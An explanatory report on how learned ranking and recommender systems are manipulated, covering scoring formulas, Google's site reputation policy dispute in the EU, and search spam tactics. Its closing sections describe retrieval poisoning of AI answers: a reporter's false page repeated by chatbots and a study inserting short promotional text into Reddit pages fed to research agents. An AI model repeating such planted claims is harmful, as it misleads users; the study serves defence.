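# Human intervention against manipulation of learned ranking and recommender systems

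## How learned rankings work and which inputs outsiders control

Search engines, social media feeds, online shops and review sites all put items in an order, and few people look far down it. A learned ranking system orders items by a score, using a formula that engineers fit wholly or partly to data. A recommender system is a ranking system that uses past behaviour to choose items for a particular user, usually without a typed query. Both depend on signals, which are measured quantities such as links, clicks, ratings or watch time, and the public produces most of them. A higher position brings readers, buyers and income, so some people produce signals to deceive the system by buying links, inventing reviewers or running accounts that click on command. Manipulation here means any action meant to raise or lower an item's position by deceiving the system about what its signals should measure.

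Operators respond to manipulation with both more software and people. Engineers design signals that are harder to fake, experts label examples, reviewers decide doubtful cases, and investigators look for new schemes and impose penalties. How much any of these people can achieve depends on how the system computes the score and who supplies each input.

### The ranking pipeline

Scoring everything for every request would take too long, so large systems work in stages. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which works this way. According to the notes to that code (X, 2026), the software first gathers candidate posts, both recent ones from accounts the user follows and ones by strangers that a similarity search picks out. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked accounts. A model scores what remains, further rules adjust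 the scores, and the software keeps the highest-scoring posts. A last filter drops deleted posts, spam and violent material.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walkthrough of the August 2026 version, reports that scoring cuts a few thousand candidate posts to 50. Of these, 35 reach the feed and the other 15 are held in reserve to replace posts that fail the last filter. To keep one prolific account from filling the screen, the adjustment rules reduce an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, with a floor of 25%.

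Web search is built in much the same way. Google combines more than 100 raw signals into top-level signals, and combines those into a single score. Components called "twiddlers" re-rank the results already selected. These details come from the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of call notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust case over Google's search business.

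Once the list is on the screen, the system logs the user's response, which may be a click, a reply, a long look, a complaint, or nothing. Engineers then use the log to retrain the models that produce later lists. Arvind Narayanan emphasized the importance of this step in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter's models learned how to rank posts from past engagement; the code did not specify it directly. Narayanan added that two models with the same training data but different algorithms generally behave more alike than two with the same algorithm but different data. The data are therefore the better target for someone who wants to change a ranking, and the public already helps produce them.

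### PageRank

The oldest of the three scoring methods described here uses only links. Google began as a research prototype that made heavy use of them, with a database of at least 24 million pages, as Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, reported. Its score, PageRank, was an attempt to measure mechanically the "human interest and attention" that pages receive, in the words of *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). The idea is that a page matters if pages that matter link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score r of a page p as

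r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · 1/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of outgoing links on q, so each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to. N is the number of pages on the web. The decay factor α, often 0.85, sets how much of the score comes from links. The rest is a small fixed amount that every page gets.

In a web of six pages, two shops, A and B, compete for the top place. One blog links only to A, and a second blog links to B and to a news page. The sixth page is an empty site with no links in or out. Each page starts with the fixed amount, 0.15/6 = 0.025. Shop A also receives 85% of the first blog's score and reaches 0.046. Shop B receives 85% of half the second blog's score and reaches 0.036, so A ranks first. If the owner of the empty site then adds one link to B, B gains another 0.021, rises to 0.057 and overtakes A, although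 nothing about either shop has changed.

On the real web, one link from an empty page adds almost nothing to the target's score, because N is enormous. But every new page receives the fixed amount, which is never zero, so spammers can create large numbers of bogus pages that all link to a single target. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe this tactic and an easier one, in which spammers post links on unmoderated message boards to draw on the score of a reputable site.

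The operator decides which pages to index, sets α, and can also change who gets the fixed amount. TrustRank, proposed by Gyöngyi and colleagues, reserves it for sites that a human expert has approved. Outsiders supply the pages and the links, which are nearly everything else in the formula. The exhibit from the US Department of Justice lists PageRank as one of the factors that still feed Google's measures of page quality.

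### Matrix factorisation

PageRank in this form gives a page one score for everybody. A recommender needs a score that differs from user to user, and a standard way to get one is matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explained after using it in their winning entries to the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings. The model gives each item i a vector q(i), a list of numbers, and each user u a vector p(u) of the same length. The numbers describe traits that the software infers from the pattern of ratings. Some traits correspond to something recognisable, such as comedy against drama, and some to nothing anyone can name. The predicted rating is

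r̂(u,i) = μ + b(i) + b(u) + q(i) · p(u)

μ is the average of all ratings, b(i) is how far the item's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b(u) is how generous or harsh the user tends to be. The last term multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when the item has qualities the user likes. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to be rated 0.5 above that, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to rate films 0.3 below it. Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars before the last term adjusts for his particular tastes.

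The software learns these values by minimizing the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings for all known ratings, plus a penalty (of strength λ) on large values. The penalty keeps a handful of ratings from producing extreme scores. Every rating adds a term to the sum of squared gaps, regardless of who gave it.

A single rating changes b(i) more when the item has few other ratings, so new and obscure items are the easiest to manipulate. Without the user terms, the best value of b(i) is the sum of the deviations of the item's ratings from the overall average μ, divided by the number of those ratings plus λ. Suppose that μ is 3.7 and λ is 2. A well-known film with 200 ratings averaging 4 stars has a b(i) of about 0.30. A new film with two ratings of 4 stars has a b(i) of only 0.15 because of the penalty. One more rating, of 5 stars, raises the new film to 0.38 and puts it ahead.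 The same rating would raise the well-known film by only about 0.005.

Outsiders can also influence predictions in a less obvious way, through the vectors. When an account rates an item higher than the model predicted, the fitting procedure moves the item's vector towards the account's vector, which raises the item's predicted rating for every genuine user with similar tastes. Fake-profile attacks use invented or hired accounts to shift a recommender's output in this way.

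The operator chooses the length of the vectors, the penalty and the kinds of behaviour to count. It can also trust some ratings less than others. Koren and colleagues suggest attaching a confidence weight to each rating, citing "adversarial users" as one reason. Outsiders supply the accounts, the ratings and the implicit feedback, such as purchases, browsing and mouse movements, that many systems use where ratings are scarce. Vector multiplication has spread well beyond star ratings. X uses it to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and Google uses it in RankEmbed, one of its newer signals, to match pages to queries.

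### The weighted engagement score

Most large social platforms rank by predicted engagement. For each candidate post, a model estimates how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on, and the score is

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Actions the operator welcomes have positive weights, and actions such as blocking or reporting have negative ones. Twitter published its weights in 2023. X left the weights out when it released a rebuilt system in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). It added the working values on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). In that version a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234.

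*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that those weights multiply probabilities, not counts, so many readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Say a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 1 in 5,000 chance of reporting it. The three terms are then 0.05, 0.05 and about −0.047. The large negative weight mostly makes up for how rare reports are, but if the chance of a report doubles, the score falls almost to zero.

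The weights are the operator's most direct control over the ranking, and it can change them at will. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet in the 2023 formula, and a like counted half as much as a retweet. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes. By August 2026, it was worth ten. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December.

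Outsiders control the post itself, the accounts behind it and the actions those accounts take. They cannot change the weights, and pressing the report button does not subtract 234 points from a rival. The accounts' actions affect the ranking indirectly, by entering the log from which the model learns its probabilities. Coordinated reports may also trigger moderation systems outside the formula. Like counts may matter at the candidate stage too, since Mick reads the code as opening more routes to strangers once a post has some likes. The formula therefore blocks the crudest vote-stuffing but not slower manipulation through the training data.

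### From position to clicks and back

The log would be biased even if everyone were honest, because people can respond only to what they see, and they see the top of the list first. Suppose two pages are equally good, but 30% of searchers click the one in first place and 15% click the one in second, only because of their positions. A system that measures quality by click rate will score the first page twice as high and keep it first, where it will continue to collect more clicks.

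An early Google signal compared how often users saw a link with how often they clicked it, and engineers found that the link's position distorted the result. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the second, and the signal would have reinforced the existing order, according to the exhibit from the US Department of Justice. A Google engineer then developed a version that corrects for position.

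This flaw amplifies manipulation. Suppose bought links lift a mediocre page to the top for a few weeks. Real people then click on it, using real accounts and devices and with ordinary timing, so a classifier would find nothing fake about the clicks. Navboost, Google's count of how often users click a given page for a given query, covers the most recent 13 months. Unless some other rule discounts them, the clicks from those few weeks could keep helping the page rank for a year after the bought links are gone. Correcting for position helps, but it doesn't account for how the page reached that position.

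The size of a push is a poor guide to its effect. Twitter at one time multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned against reading this as two to four times the reach. The actual gain could be smaller or larger because it depends on many rounds of users responding and the system reacting. This feedback can also work against the manipulator. A page that disappoints everyone who opens it will collect short visits and complaints, and a system that counts those will push it down again. Passable items probably gain the most, because they are good enough to keep the clicks that the manipulation first brought them.

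Even honest engagement does not always indicate quality. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed put engagement above all else and showed people more of what they hate. Google avoids simply predicting clicks because, according to the call notes, clicks are "easily manipulated" and are a poor proxy for a better user experience.

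### Classifiers and how to measure them

Operators run classifiers alongside the ranking model. These are programs that sort items into classes, here manipulative and honest, usually by computing a score for each item and flagging those above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged items that are manipulative, and recall is the share of manipulative items that are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more manipulation but also flags more honest items, so recall tends to rise as precision falls.

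X sets this trade-off differently for different posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's stricter rules for posts by strangers include a spam classifier tuned for high recall, because a user loses little when a stranger's post is wrongly hidden. Posts from followed accounts skip this classifier, because a mistake there would hide something the user had asked to see.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are manipulative. Suppose a site has a million reviews, 1% of them fake, and a classifier that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the honest reviews. It flags 9,000 fakes and 19,800 honest reviews, a precision of 31%. If only 0.1% of the reviews are fake, the same classifier flags 900 fakes and 19,980 honest reviews, and its precision falls to about 4%. A site that deleted every flagged review would then remove about 22 honest ones for each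 fake.

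## What counts as manipulation

Calculating precision or recall requires first deciding which items are manipulative. This is easy for a bot-written review but harder for a newspaper that rents out part of its website, a practice that Google, Europe's publishers and the European Commission argued about for much of 2025 and 2026.

Google's rules for web search define spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its systems into featuring content prominently, and the definition now extends to AI-written answers. But it leaves "manipulate" undefined. The detailed rules identify manipulation by people's intent, the means they use and the effect on users, often mixing these criteria in one sentence.

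### Intent, means and effect

Under an intent test, anything people do in order to rank is manipulation. Google's rule on link spam comes close to this, since it covers links created "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings". Such a test covers tactics nobody has invented yet, but it also covers useful work, because almost everyone who publishes for money wants to rank. Suppose a plumber notices that people search for the cost of a new boiler, and replaces a vague page with a list of prices in order to rank. Readers are better off, yet the test counts the change as manipulation. Google's rule on mass-produced pages avoids this result by covering only pages whose main purpose is to manipulate rankings "and not helping users". Even then, a reviewer has to infer the motive from the page.

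A means test bans particular methods, such as lying, fake identities or payment, whatever the motive. Google's ban on cloaking, which means showing one page to the search engine and a different one to visitors, is mostly of this kind, and a reviewer can check for cloaking by loading the page both ways. But a ban on these methods misses a site that stitches together 50,000 pages from other people's articles and publishes them openly under its own name. The owner has not lied, used a fake identity or paid anyone, yet the pages crowd the search results, and Google bans them under its rule on mass-produced pages. Banning payment also makes the test too broad, because it rules out ordinary advertising.

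Under an effect test, manipulation is whatever leaves users with worse results. Google's rule on "thin affiliation" is close to this test. It covers pages that earn commission on sales but only copy the merchant's product descriptions, adding nothing of value. Suppose an excellent but unknown restaurant buys 50 fake reviews and rises to the rank its cooking deserves. Diners are no worse off, so by this test the owner has not manipulated the ratings. Competitors will copy the owner, though, and once they all buy reviews the ratings are worthless. The test also counts a dull, honest page as manipulation if it happens to rank first, because it makes the results worse. Measuring the effect also requires knowing what users would otherwise have seen.

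The definition given earlier requires both intent and a means, deceiving the system about its signals. It covers damage to the signal but not damage to the user. The restaurant's fake reviews count as manipulation even if the food is good, because a review should record a real meal. The plumber's price list doesn't count, because the words on a page should show what the page offers, and now they do. The 50,000 stitched pages are less clear, because they count only if the system treats each page as original work.

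### Four hard cases

| Case | Done to change a ranking? | Deception, fake identity or payment? | Worse results for users? | Deceives the system about a signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page honestly rewritten to answer a query better | Yes | No | No | No |
| A paid link, disclosed to readers | Often | Payment only | Usually not | Yes, if the software still counts it as an endorsement |
| Residents praising a mediocre restaurant to divert tourists | Yes | False praise from real people | For tourists, if it works | Yes |
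| Real customers mass-reviewing a firm in protest | Yes | No | Depends on the complaint | Depends on what the rating should measure |

Paid links are an awkward case because disclosing them to readers doesn't disclose them to the ranking software. Google accepts buying and selling links as a normal part of the web's economy, provided that the seller adds a tag ("nofollow" or "sponsored") to the link's code so that the software gives it no ranking credit. The tag matters because PageRank counts links as signs of human interest, and a bought link doesn't show that interest. Since readers don't see the tag, a newspaper can print "advertisement" above a paid link, deceive no reader, and still break the rule by leaving the tag out. A tagged link with no visible label may mislead readers without affecting the ranking.

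In 2024, Londoners on Reddit were complaining that influencers had made the Black Pig, a restaurant in Borough Market, too popular. One influencer had found queues of more than 200 people there. According to CCM's *Fake Reviews to Fool AI* (2024), a group then set out to flood Google with praise for the Angus Steakhouse, which locals like less, so that AI systems would send tourists there instead. A means test that looks for hired reviewers or invented accounts would probably miss this, since the reviewers seem to have been real, unpaid people. Under the effect test, the campaign was manipulation only if it worked, and CCM gives no evidence that it diverted anybody. If it did work, it sent tourists to a worse restaurant but shortened the queue for residents, so the answer depends on whose results matter. Looking at the signal is simpler, because a review should report what its author thought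 of the food and these did not.

A protest by real customers is harder to classify. Suppose that 2,000 members of a gym chain all give it one star in the same week to lower its rating. Their reviews are useful to prospective members if they are angry that the gym won't let them cancel, but contain no information about the gym if they are angry that its owner gave money to a political party. Whether the second protest is manipulation depends on whether the site's operator intends the rating to measure the service or customers' general opinion of the firm.

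Most people could agree roughly on what a star rating should measure. They have not agreed about the reputation of a whole website.

### Google's site reputation policy

Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, is about as good as the other pages on its domain. This helps a newspaper's latest article, which has had no time to collect links or clicks. It also means that a casino promoter whose page would not rank on the promoter's own site can pay the newspaper to host it, a practice known in the trade as "parasite SEO" (search engine optimisation).

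The site reputation abuse policy forbids a site to publish third-party content mainly to benefit from ranking signals that the host has already earned, chiefly through its own material. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) defines "third-party" broadly, to include work by users, freelancers, white-label services (companies whose material other firms publish under their own brands) and anyone else the host doesn't employ directly. Publishing such work doesn't in itself breach the policy, which allows syndicated news, forums, opinion columns and advertorials aimed at the publication's own readers.

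"Mainly because" is a test of intent, so Google's reviewers look for outward signs. They assess how much control the host has over the content and whether the content is fully integrated with the main site. They may compare its design and typography with the rest of the site and check whether its quality falls below the site's usual standard. They also check whether someone openly takes responsibility for the page, whether there are reasons to doubt the stated author, and whether identical or nearly identical copies appear on other sites. Google says that no single factor is necessary or sufficient and that other evidence may matter.

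In one of its worked examples, Google would be unlikely to act against a coupon section that a publisher runs with a specialist company, on different publishing software from the main site. Readers can reach the section from the home page. A clear notice says that the section is commercial and that the publisher is editorially responsible for it, and the publisher handles complaints about broken codes. The partners have selected and sorted the offers for this publication, though some of the codes are available elsewhere.

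In another example, a world-famous business publication has an article that links to a marketplace for CBD oils, which are cannabis extracts. The article has no named author or editor and no notice that it is commercial. No menu or section of the site leads to it, and its text duplicates the marketplace's own. Google would probably act against this article, but only in results shown outside the European Economic Area.

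Both cases are easy because nearly all the evidence in each points the same way. Google gives no weights for the factors, so it is hard to predict how a reviewer would judge a coupon page with the publisher's typeface, a proper disclaimer and the same codes as forty other sites. Some factors are also easier for a publisher to satisfy than others. Adding a byline and matching the typeface might take an afternoon, while original material costs money every week. Duplication is therefore probably the most informative of the four factors.

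### From the first rule to the European case

The rule was narrower when Google announced it in March 2024, to take effect on 5 May. Under Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), a page broke the rule only if its purpose was to manipulate rankings and the host did not closely oversee it, so a publisher that closely supervised its coupon pages had a defence. The definition also described such pages as offering little or no value to users, so the rule drew on effect as well as intent.

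Google removed that defence on 19 November 2024. It had reviewed cases involving licensing deals, part-ownership and white-label partnerships, and concluded that "no amount of first-party involvement" altered the third-party nature of the content or made it fair to exploit the host's signals. The new definition also dropped any mention of value to users, so the test depended almost entirely on intent. By March 2025 Google's list of abuses included two that mattered a great deal to publishers. One was running a white-label company's coupons mainly to profit from the news site's reputation. The other was moving into a new subject mostly with freelance work because the work would rank better on an established site.

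The trade news site Search Engine Roundtable reported in November 2024 that Google still enforced the policy entirely through manual actions, which are penalties it imposes after a person reviews a site, but planned to automate enforcement eventually. Search Engine Land's *Google sending manual actions for site reputation abuse in Germany* reports that the penalties reached Italy, Spain and France in January 2025 and, about a week later, apparently Germany, where news sites dropped out of the top results for a coupon search.

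That April, four associations of press publishers appealed to the European Commission, which enforces competition law in the EU. Their statement, *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google’s "Site Reputation Abuse"* (European Publishers Council), objected that Google was penalising sites for working with outside providers regardless of editorial oversight or quality. It reported sharp falls in ranking in at least five countries but gave no figures. *Google's spam policy hit by EU antitrust complaint from German media company* (Foo, 2025) reported that ActMeraki, a Hamburg media company, had also complained to the Commission. Google replied that users had told it parasite SEO made search worse, and that site owners could ask for reconsideration.

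The publishers' most specific evidence is an anecdote. *Breaking Down the EU’s Investigation into Google’s Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) quotes Richard Reeves, who runs the Association of Online Publishers, on a publisher that dropped its coupon suppliers and brought all the work in-house as soon as Google announced the policy. Reeves said Google penalised it anyway, and its coupon traffic never recovered. If this is accurate, Google was punishing content that no longer fitted its own description of third-party material. One unnamed publisher is weak evidence, but Reeves also said that publishers in general had no way to know how much freelance work was too much, or how long they would have to use their own staff before Google considered a new section normal.

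In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts special duties on the largest platforms. Articles 6(5) and 6(12) oblige Google to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions in its search engine and rankings. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) summarises the Commission's worry that Google was demoting publishers for a "common and legitimate" way of earning money. The Commission aimed to finish within 12 months, and a breach could have cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

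At least one American court has given Google more freedom. Search Engine Roundtable's *US Court Sides With Google Over Penalizing Web Sites For Spam* (2017) describes a ruling that Google's removal of a company's sites from its results was speech protected by the First Amendment.

### The case for each side

Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* set out the company's argument when the investigation opened. In its example, a payday lender pays a respected website to carry its promotions. Readers trust the page because it carries the site's name, and the software ranks it accordingly, but the content is the lender's. Google argues that if it permits this, lenders who pay for a place on a famous site will outrank competitors who spend the money on improving their own pages. Google also says a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid,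 reasonable and consistently applied.

The publishers' trade group News Media Europe replied with *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), a post that imitates Google's almost line by line. It argues that a newspaper has built up its reputation and audience, and that lending them to a commercial partner is a legitimate way to pay for reporting when other income is falling. The argument is strongest for pages that the newspaper supervises and clearly labels as commercial, because a reader who finds a working coupon there has not been deceived. Kirkwood also quotes an accusation by Thomas Höppner, the complainants' lawyer, that Google launched its own coupon services in the affected markets directly after penalising its rivals. If so, Google stood to gain from a broad definition of manipulation, whether or not the rule was a good one.

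The two sides mostly have different pages in mind. Google's case is strong where readers are mistaken about whose content they are reading, and much weaker where the publisher vouches for the page. The publishers' comparison with ordinary sponsorship is also incomplete. Advertisers have always paid newspapers for access to their readers, but when a page gets all its visitors from Google and no regular reader would come across it, the publisher is selling a position in Google's results. Neither side's post contains measurements of how the policy affected what searchers found.

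### The change of August 2026

Google made the Commission an offer in May 2026 but never published the full terms, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026). Google announced the outcome on 28 August in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). From 30 August, manual actions under this policy would no longer affect results shown to people searching in the EEA (the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), but would still apply everywhere else. A page can therefore appear in results for someone in Berlin but not for someone in Boston, as Rijo (2026) observed in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*. Google also let eligible sites seek mediation if an appeal failed to settle the dispute.

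Within the EEA, Google may instead classify the offending section as separate from the main domain. Google then no longer presumes that the section's pages match the rest of the site, and the ranking systems gradually learn to score the section on its own record. Rijo contrasts this with a demotion, which pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank. Suppose a casino page would score 40 by itself, but a newspaper's reputation lifts it to 70. Separation would gradually bring it back towards 40, whereas a manual action might push it down to 10.

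Separation fits the definition based on signals rather well, because Google doesn't have to prove a motive. It only has to stop treating the newspaper's reputation as evidence about pages that have little to do with the newspaper, and it already had systems for doing so in November 2024. But separation is a weaker deterrent than a penalty, which may leave a host worse off than when it started. Under separation alone, a host can lose no more than it gained, and it keeps the gain until Google notices and for some time afterwards.

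Publishers also won concessions outside Europe, because Google's new review criteria apply worldwide. Google removed white-label coupons and freelance-led new sections from its list of abuses. Its examples of acceptable practice now include a coupon section run with an outside partner and a news site's new cooking section by a freelancer, with affiliate links. Reviewers everywhere now consider the host's editorial oversight, which Google had declared irrelevant in November 2024. Still, the European exemption covers only manual actions, and The Next Web pointed out in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that automated systems do most of the ranking.

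*Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from ITIF, an American think tank critical of the DMA, argues that Google gave way to the threat of a fine before the Commission had found any violation, and that Europeans could see more spam as a result. Researchers could now test that prediction. The same pages face a penalty in one region but not in another, so comparing identical searches in Dublin and New York would give some idea of what the manual actions do for users, although results also differ between countries for other reasons.

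*Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commission welcomed the change and said it would monitor how Google applied the new policy. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the change the "repeal" of a policy that had unfairly penalised publishers. The 12 months the Commission had allowed itself for the case ran out in November 2026. No closing decision was evident by early December, so it is unclear whether the case has been closed.

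## How search results and AI-written answers are gamed

Renting space on a newspaper's website is only one way to fake a search signal. Spammers can fake all three of the basic signals that the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim listed in early 2025: the links to a page, the words on it, and clicks, including how long users stay on the page before going back to the results. Google combines these signals into a measure of how well a page matches a query, and scores page quality separately, according to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), another exhibit from the antitrust case.

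### Text

Search engines use the words on a page to identify its topic, which assumes that the author wrote them for readers. Keyword stuffing exploits this assumption. A plumber's page might list 200 towns or repeat "cheap boiler repair" in every sentence, and software that matches words will score it as more relevant, though readers would find it worse.

Pages stuffed with keywords put readers off, so some spammers hide the extra words, for example with white text on a white background. Search software reads the page's code, where hidden words look much like any others. Google allows some hidden text, such as menus that unfold and text that only screen readers pick up, so its software has to infer why the author hid the words.

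Cloaking, which shows the search engine one page and visitors another, is usually easy to expose by loading the page as each of them would, but some operators guard against this check. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026) describes Gootloader, a malware operation that the security firm Sophos analysed in 2021. Its hacked pages showed selected visitors from Google a fake message board that repeated their exact search terms and offered a harmful download. Other visitors saw filler text, as did anyone who returned to the page.

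### Links

A link is useful evidence about a page because another publisher chose to give it. Link farms, groups of sites built mainly to link to one another or to a client, remove that choice, as do links that people buy with cash or free goods, swap in bulk, or leave in forum signatures. These links pass as genuine because a link's code records where it leads but not why somebody put it there.

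Abuse of expired domains is harder to spot because the links are genuine. When a school or charity gives up its web address, existing links still point there. A casino that buys the address inherits those links, even though nobody who made them was recommending a casino. Google's spam policies have prohibited this by name since March 2024.

Engineers have made fake links less effective by changing how links count. Kim described today's PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source, similar to TrustRank, so a link farm whose pages link only to each other should gain little. Google can also cancel the effect of spam links without penalising the site that received them. According to PPC Land (2026), the site then permanently loses any ranking benefit from those links, even if its owner cleans up.

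### Clicks

Someone who clicks a result and stays on the page has probably found something useful. To fake this, people run programs or hire workers to search for a phrase, click the client's page and stay on it. The log records the visit and its length, but not whether the visitor wanted the page.

As with ratings, fake clicks have the most effect where real ones are scarce. If a small-town locksmith's search result gets ten clicks a month, twenty fake clicks would triple its total, but they would make no visible difference to a result that gets 100,000. Google's spam rules ban automated queries, which should cover programs that search and click, but the ban doesn't apply to workers who do this by hand.

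### Content farms and the quality score

Around 2008 Google ran into a problem with companies known as content farms, which were paying students 50 cents an article and publishing thousands of articles on each topic. The companies didn't need fake words, links or clicks, because their articles were about what people searched for. An article about removing wine stains matched a search on that topic but told the reader very little.

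The low price made this profitable. A thousand articles cost $500, so an article that earned a tenth of a cent in advertising per visit would pay for itself after 500 visits. A specialist who spent two days testing stain removers would need far more readers to break even, and would have to compete with dozens of cheap pages for the same search.

The exhibit from the US Department of Justice records that Google "had a huge problem" with content farms. In response, Kim started a page-quality team to identify authoritative sources. Matching words to queries couldn't distinguish a content farm from a specialist, because both were on topic. The team's quality score estimates how trustworthy a source is, and it stays largely the same across queries because it depends mostly on the site.

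A site-level score works against the farms' business model. When only relevance counts, each new article is another chance to rank, but a site-level score also marks down the 1,000th article for the poor record of the 999 before it. In 2025, Kim still called the score "hugely important" and said that people complained most about page quality.

### Reputation

Google assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site, so hackers hijack established sites and add pages that inherit their ranking history. Sophos found that a legitimate Canadian medical practice's website ranked first on Google for a narrowly defined type of property agreement because the Gootloader operation had planted a page there. Sophos estimated that the operation was using about 400 hacked servers at any one time.

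Site owners often fail to notice because their own pages may look unchanged. Renting a section of a publisher's site also exploits the site's reputation, but with the owner's consent.

Attackers have used search results to spread malware since at least 2010. That year, Rijo recounts, Google reported that it had checked 240 million pages over 13 months and found over 11,000 domains spreading fake anti-virus software. Attackers were then pushing such pages into the results for trending searches. In December 2025 a group called Black Cat got fake installers for Chrome and other software to the top of Microsoft's Bing results. Rijo cites an estimate by China's national cyber-emergency centre and the security firm ThreatBook that the group compromised about 277,800 computers in China within two weeks. The 2010 figure counts domains and the 2025 figure counts computers, so they don't show whether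 the problem has grown.

### Mass-produced AI text

Language models have cut the price of an article from 50 cents to almost nothing. Kim said AI was making the complaints about quality worse. Google's rule on mass-produced pages, also introduced in March 2024, applies to unoriginal, low-value content "no matter how it's created".

Under that wording, even a perfect detector of AI writing could not enforce the rule on its own, because the rule allows helpful pages drafted with AI and bans content farms even if students write the pages. Software has to estimate whether a page is useful, which is much harder than estimating who or what wrote it.

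Google's main automated defence is SpamBrain, an AI system that Google says it improves from time to time to catch new types of spam. By late August 2026, Google had announced three improvements that year. It called each one "normal" and didn't say what it targeted, so outsiders can't tell how much AI-made spam SpamBrain catches. They can't learn much from search rankings either. An update in August and September 2025 took 27 days, yet SISTRIX, a company that tracks rankings, found less movement than on a typical day.

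PPC Land also reports that fabricated stories about company earnings were still appearing in Google Finance 19 days after the June 2026 update had finished. One case doesn't show the overall miss rate, but this failure is conspicuous because the stories were in one of Google's own products and PPC Land had already documented the pattern. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, reports on Google research into why AI-generated spam is becoming harder to catch and why filters that look only at content may no longer be enough. Google had much the same difficulty with content farms, whose articles each looked relevant on their own.

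### Why AI answers change the target

AI-written answers still depend on search. Google says its ranking systems first retrieve relevant pages, and a model then uses the information in them to write a response with links, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may also run several related searches at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might search for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them.

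A planted page can influence an AI-written answer without outranking its rivals, as long as it is among the pages retrieved and contains something the model will repeat. In a list of ten links, the page in eighth place gets few visits, and readers can compare it with the others. A model may retrieve the eighth page along with the first and include a sentence from it in the answer. That sentence appears in the same confident tone as the rest, and the reader may never open the source.

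In February 2026, BBC reporter Germain used a false web page to get chatbots to present him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*). The page, on his own website, took 20 minutes to write and cited a championship that never took place. Within 24 hours Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact, although Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026). The test was easy because the page had little competition and, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted, almost nobody searches for the topic.

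### The Cornell Tech study

A new page on a popular topic may never be retrieved because it competes with many others. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines what happens when someone instead adds a line to a page that AI systems already use. The Cornell Tech paper drew wide attention in June, after 404 Media covered it in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*.

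Deep-research agents answer a question by running many searches and writing a report with sources. In one study, researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as brunch places, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses they retrieved were on sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. Some pages also came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

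For each topic, the researchers picked the public page that a system retrieved most often. They intercepted the search results on their way to the system and added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or business. Nothing false went onto the live web. The added words had no effect unless the system retrieved the page on its own.

| System | Retrieved the altered page | Mentioned the fake after retrieving it | Mentioned the fake, all runs |
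|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The paper's headline range of 38% to 51% applies only to runs in which the system retrieved the altered page. Over all runs, a 13-word alteration to one page got the fake into 22% to 37% of reports.

Thirteen words make up a large part of a search excerpt, so the researchers also added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The addition was at most 4% of the text a system retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports still mentioned the fake.

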